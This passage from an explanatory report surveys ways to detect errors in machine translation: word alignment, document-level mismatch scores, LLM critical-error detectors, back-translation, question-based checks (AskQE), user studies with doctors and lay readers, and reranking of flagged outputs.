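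Alignment can still save a reviewer time. Someone who read only the 76 flagged translations would cover 39% of the set and find 77% of the additions. Counting a translation as flagged when either check flagged it gave the same result as alignment alone, so quality estimation added nothing here.

On other material, the balance between the two methods was different. Each cell gives precision first and then recall.

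| Test set | Quality estimation | Word alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 44 examples from an automatic post-editing system | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| 4,901 translations from a 2024 competition | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| 955 examples collected during development | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |

The competition set was fairly easy. Most of its 54 bad outputs were refusals or comments by the LLM, and the good translations all had perfect human scores, which made false alarms less likely. On the development examples, alignment had lower precision and recall than quality estimation. Combining the two raised recall to 0.75, but precision fell to 0.36. A company therefore has to test a check on its own kind of text before relying on published figures.

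### Checking whole documents

CheckAlign looks for unlinked words only in the target, so it cannot find omissions. The same idea can be applied to the source, where a word without a counterpart may have been left out of the translation. Wastl and colleagues extended the idea to whole documents, without first having to split both texts into sentences and match them.

One method gives every word a vector that reflects its context and compares each source word with each target word. A word's mismatch score is 1 minus its highest similarity to any word in the other text. If the source word "unless" has similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the words of a three-word translation, its score is 0.7, which suggests an omission. A high score for a target word suggests an addition.

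Long documents cause false matches because names, conjunctions and punctuation marks recur throughout. To reduce these, Wastl and colleagues first divide each document into two large blocks and compare them. They keep the matching pairs and some neighbouring areas, then halve the block size and repeat until they reach individual words. This prevents a word near the end of the source from matching a similar word near the beginning of the translation.

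The scores were tested against professional annotations of omissions and additions. Each figure is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen word that was omitted or added scores higher than a randomly chosen one that was neither.

| Error and language pair | Ordinary matching | Block-by-block matching |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions, English–German | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Additions, English–German | 84.3 | 86.3 |
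| Omissions, Japanese–Chinese | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| Additions, Japanese–Chinese | 76.3 | 77.1 |

A reviewer can use these scores to find suspicious passages but not to decide whether something is missing. Omissions are so rare in these documents that most words with high scores would still be false alarms.

When asked to align texts directly, the LLM GPT-5.4 mini was competitive on single sentences in some language pairs but got almost every link wrong on full documents. Wastl and colleagues gave it only one example and no special training, so a better procedure might succeed.

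Alignment is a poor check for reversals. In the tablet example, it could flag the missing exception about the doctor and the added advice about water. But "more than two tablets" and *no menos de dos comprimidos* would align well, because alignment shows which words correspond, not whether the two sentences permit the same dose.

### Detecting critical errors

Critical error detection software classifies a translation as seriously distorting the meaning or not. These distortions include reversals, which alignment tends to miss. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) compared LLMs with older encoder models on three English–German test sets. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

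| Detector | WMT-21 | WMT-22 | SynCED-EnDe 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, an older encoder | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained further | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained further | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

Scores depended more on the test set than on the model. GPT-4o was nearly perfect on SynCED-EnDe, which combines artificial errors with manual checking, but weak on WMT-21. Chopra and colleagues attribute the gap to subtler errors in WMT-21. If so, the lower WMT-21 scores better indicate how these detectors handle fluent translations with small but serious errors. SynCED-EnDe is also balanced between translations with and without critical errors, whereas only 5.5% of the WMT-22 test translations contain one.

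They conclude that larger models and further training consistently give better results than encoders. The table supports this for GPT-4o-mini but not for LLMs in general. With instructions alone, both GPT models did worse than XLM-R-large on the two WMT sets, and GPT-OSS-20B still scored far below it on WMT-22 after training.

Further training used about 170,000 examples from the same three collections. It may have taught the models what each group of annotators counted as critical, so the gains could be smaller on a new kind of text. Newer LLMs may also do better than the ones tested. Because each collection uses a single label for all critical errors, the scores do not show how many reversals a detector finds.

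### How back-translation hides and creates errors

Back-translation lets people check a translation in a language they can't read. Software translates the text back into the source language, and the user compares the result with the original. This mainly helps the writer, because a Spanish-speaking patient who can't read the original English instructions can't read an English back-translation either.

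The method involves two translations, and either can be wrong. If the returned English differs from the original, the error may be in the second translation. The correct Spanish *su médico*, for instance, can mean "your doctor" or "his doctor", so a back-translation that reads "unless his doctor tells him to" would suggest an error that the Spanish does not contain.

The second translation can also repair a mistake in the first. In the Kansas traffic stop, the back-translation "Can I find the car?" exposed the misleading verb *buscar*. But *buscar* often corresponds to "search", so the software could have returned the trooper's original question, which would have hidden the error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), on errors in farm machinery manuals, cites a similar case from early research, in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back as perfect English.

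*IndicDBBench* (2026), a collection of database questions in Indian languages, reports that English text the system had left untranslated came through the round trip unchanged, so it matched the original perfectly. In four of five languages, its machine translations also scored higher on the round trip than professional human translations of other texts, although two of those differences were not significant. The machine translations scored higher because the database questions were repetitive and predictable. A human translator who chooses a correct but less common wording may get a lower score because the software is less likely to return the original words.

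Round-trip scores are more useful for comparing whole systems than for judging individual sentences. *INVAR-Agri* cites research in which scores based on meaning agreed well with human ratings of systems but only weakly with ratings of individual sentences.

Software checks can still help reviewers decide what to read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation on 3,000 English translations of Pali texts, selected to include more errors than usual. If reviewers read the 20% whose back-translations lost the most of the original wording, they would find 67% of the major errors, and 23% of the translations they read would contain a major error.

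A simpler score, based on how novel the source passage was and how the translation compared with other models' translations, did slightly better at 71%. The two methods found mostly the same errors, and using both raised the share only to 72.5%. This suggests that unusual sources account for much of what back-translation detects.

### Asking questions of both texts

Comparing two versions of a long sentence is tiring, and a changed detail is easy to overlook. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, try to make such details visible with questions. An LLM extracts facts from the source, and a second program removes any that the source does not support. Another LLM then writes questions about the source, guided by the remaining facts. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. The score is the average similarity of the two answers:

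AskQE = (1/N) × Σ D(source answer, back-translation answer)

N is the number of questions, and D measures how similar two answers are.

For the tablet instructions, one question might be "What is the most you can take in 24 hours?" The answer from the source is two tablets, but the back-translation of the faulty Spanish gives no maximum. A question about who can permit a higher dose would expose the omission. The invented advice to take the tablets with plenty of water is harder to catch. All the questions come from the source, so an addition affects the score only if it changes an answer.

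In tests with artificial errors, the score was lowest when the meaning had changed and highest for spelling mistakes. The method detected additions that introduced new meaning but had difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Because it depends on back-translation, it can also miss errors that back-translation hides. Ki and colleagues argue that a good system is unlikely to hide an error and is more likely to cause unnecessary caution.

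The method's decisions to accept or reject medical translations with natural errors agreed with professional annotations 75.75% of the time. The best competing score, a direct comparison with the back-translation, agreed 68.85% of the time.

This advantage may be smaller than it seems. A rule that rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed was right 74.19% of the time. Translations had an average of 3.4 questions each, so that rule must have accepted nearly all of them. Much of the accuracy could therefore come from most of the translations being acceptable. Average answer similarity also differed little between translations with critical errors (0.688) and those with only neutral ones (0.736).

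### Do these aids help people decide?

A check is useful to someone who can't read the translation only if it leads to better decisions. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions by Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw back-translations, and 30 saw one of three quality estimation labels, ranging from "consistent" with the source to missing significant parts.

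The main measure combined correctness with confidence. A correct decision made with a confidence of 4 out of 5 added 0.8 points, and a wrong one subtracted 0.8. Quality estimation raised the group's average from 11.2 to 19.6 on the published scale. Back-translation had no significant effect; the averages were 7.9 before and 8.6 after.

For dangerous errors, however, back-translations helped doctors more than quality labels did. When a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee had a high-risk translation, 91% of the doctors with back-translations decided correctly, compared with 37% of those with quality labels. For the doses of two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. The quality estimation program had labelled two of the nine riskiest translations as consistent with the source, which would encourage a doctor to trust them.

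When the translation was good, quality estimation labels helped more than back-translation, probably because awkward or faulty back-translations made some good Chinese versions look wrong. The doctors also preferred quality estimation, although it was worse at revealing dangerous errors. They rated their confidence in it at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for back-translation. The experiment covered only one language pair and deliberately included many difficult sentences.

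*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids in a study of 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information, half of them safe to share and half in need of review, first without an aid and then with one of the four. The researchers created the errors by altering human translations.

| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
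|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation by an LLM | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions with both answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

All the aids except highlighting significantly improved decisions. Highlighting is of little use to someone who cannot read the marked words. The LLM explanations caused the most changes from right decisions to wrong ones, yet participants found them as helpful as back-translations and the question table. The table produced the best results, although its lead over back-translation was not statistically significant.

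Even with the table, participants were wrong almost a quarter of the time. Most groups were also better at recognising safe translations than at spotting bad ones, but a safety check needs the reverse. Other experiments were less encouraging. *INVAR-Agri* cites one with 52 users in which back-translation increased their confidence without improving their translations.

### What a system can do after a flag

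When a check flags a translation, the software can handle the flag without human review by generating several new translations of the same source, scoring them and keeping the best. This procedure is called reranking.

Guerreiro and colleagues tried this on 200 translations flagged because their model had low confidence in them. As in the repair experiment with source share, the model produced ten alternatives for each source sentence, but this time they used COMET-QE to choose the best. Professional translators judged the results. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell to about a third of what it had been. Almost all the translations that were already correct remained correct.

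COMET-QE was better at choosing replacements in this experiment, although it had been one of the worst at detecting hallucinations. Detecting a hallucination requires scoring it lower than millions of other translations, including ones with ordinary errors, while repairing one only requires picking a good alternative from ten translations of the same sentence.

Most hallucinations in this model were unstable, so a second attempt usually avoided them. Fully detached ones were the hardest to repair, perhaps because they came from phrases the model had seen often in training.

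The repair can also fail because of errors in either of its two programs. If the detector misses a small addition, the repair never starts. The scorer may also select a fluent translation that leaves out a short phrase, as happened with the German recycling notice.

Another option is to send flagged sentences to a different translation model. The Pali results suggest this could often help, since most major errors were specific to one model. But the benchmark by Wu and colleagues contains sentences that caused hallucinations in many models, so a second model may fail on them too. The gain that Guerreiro and colleagues measured came from new attempts by the same model, so it does not show how much a second model would add.
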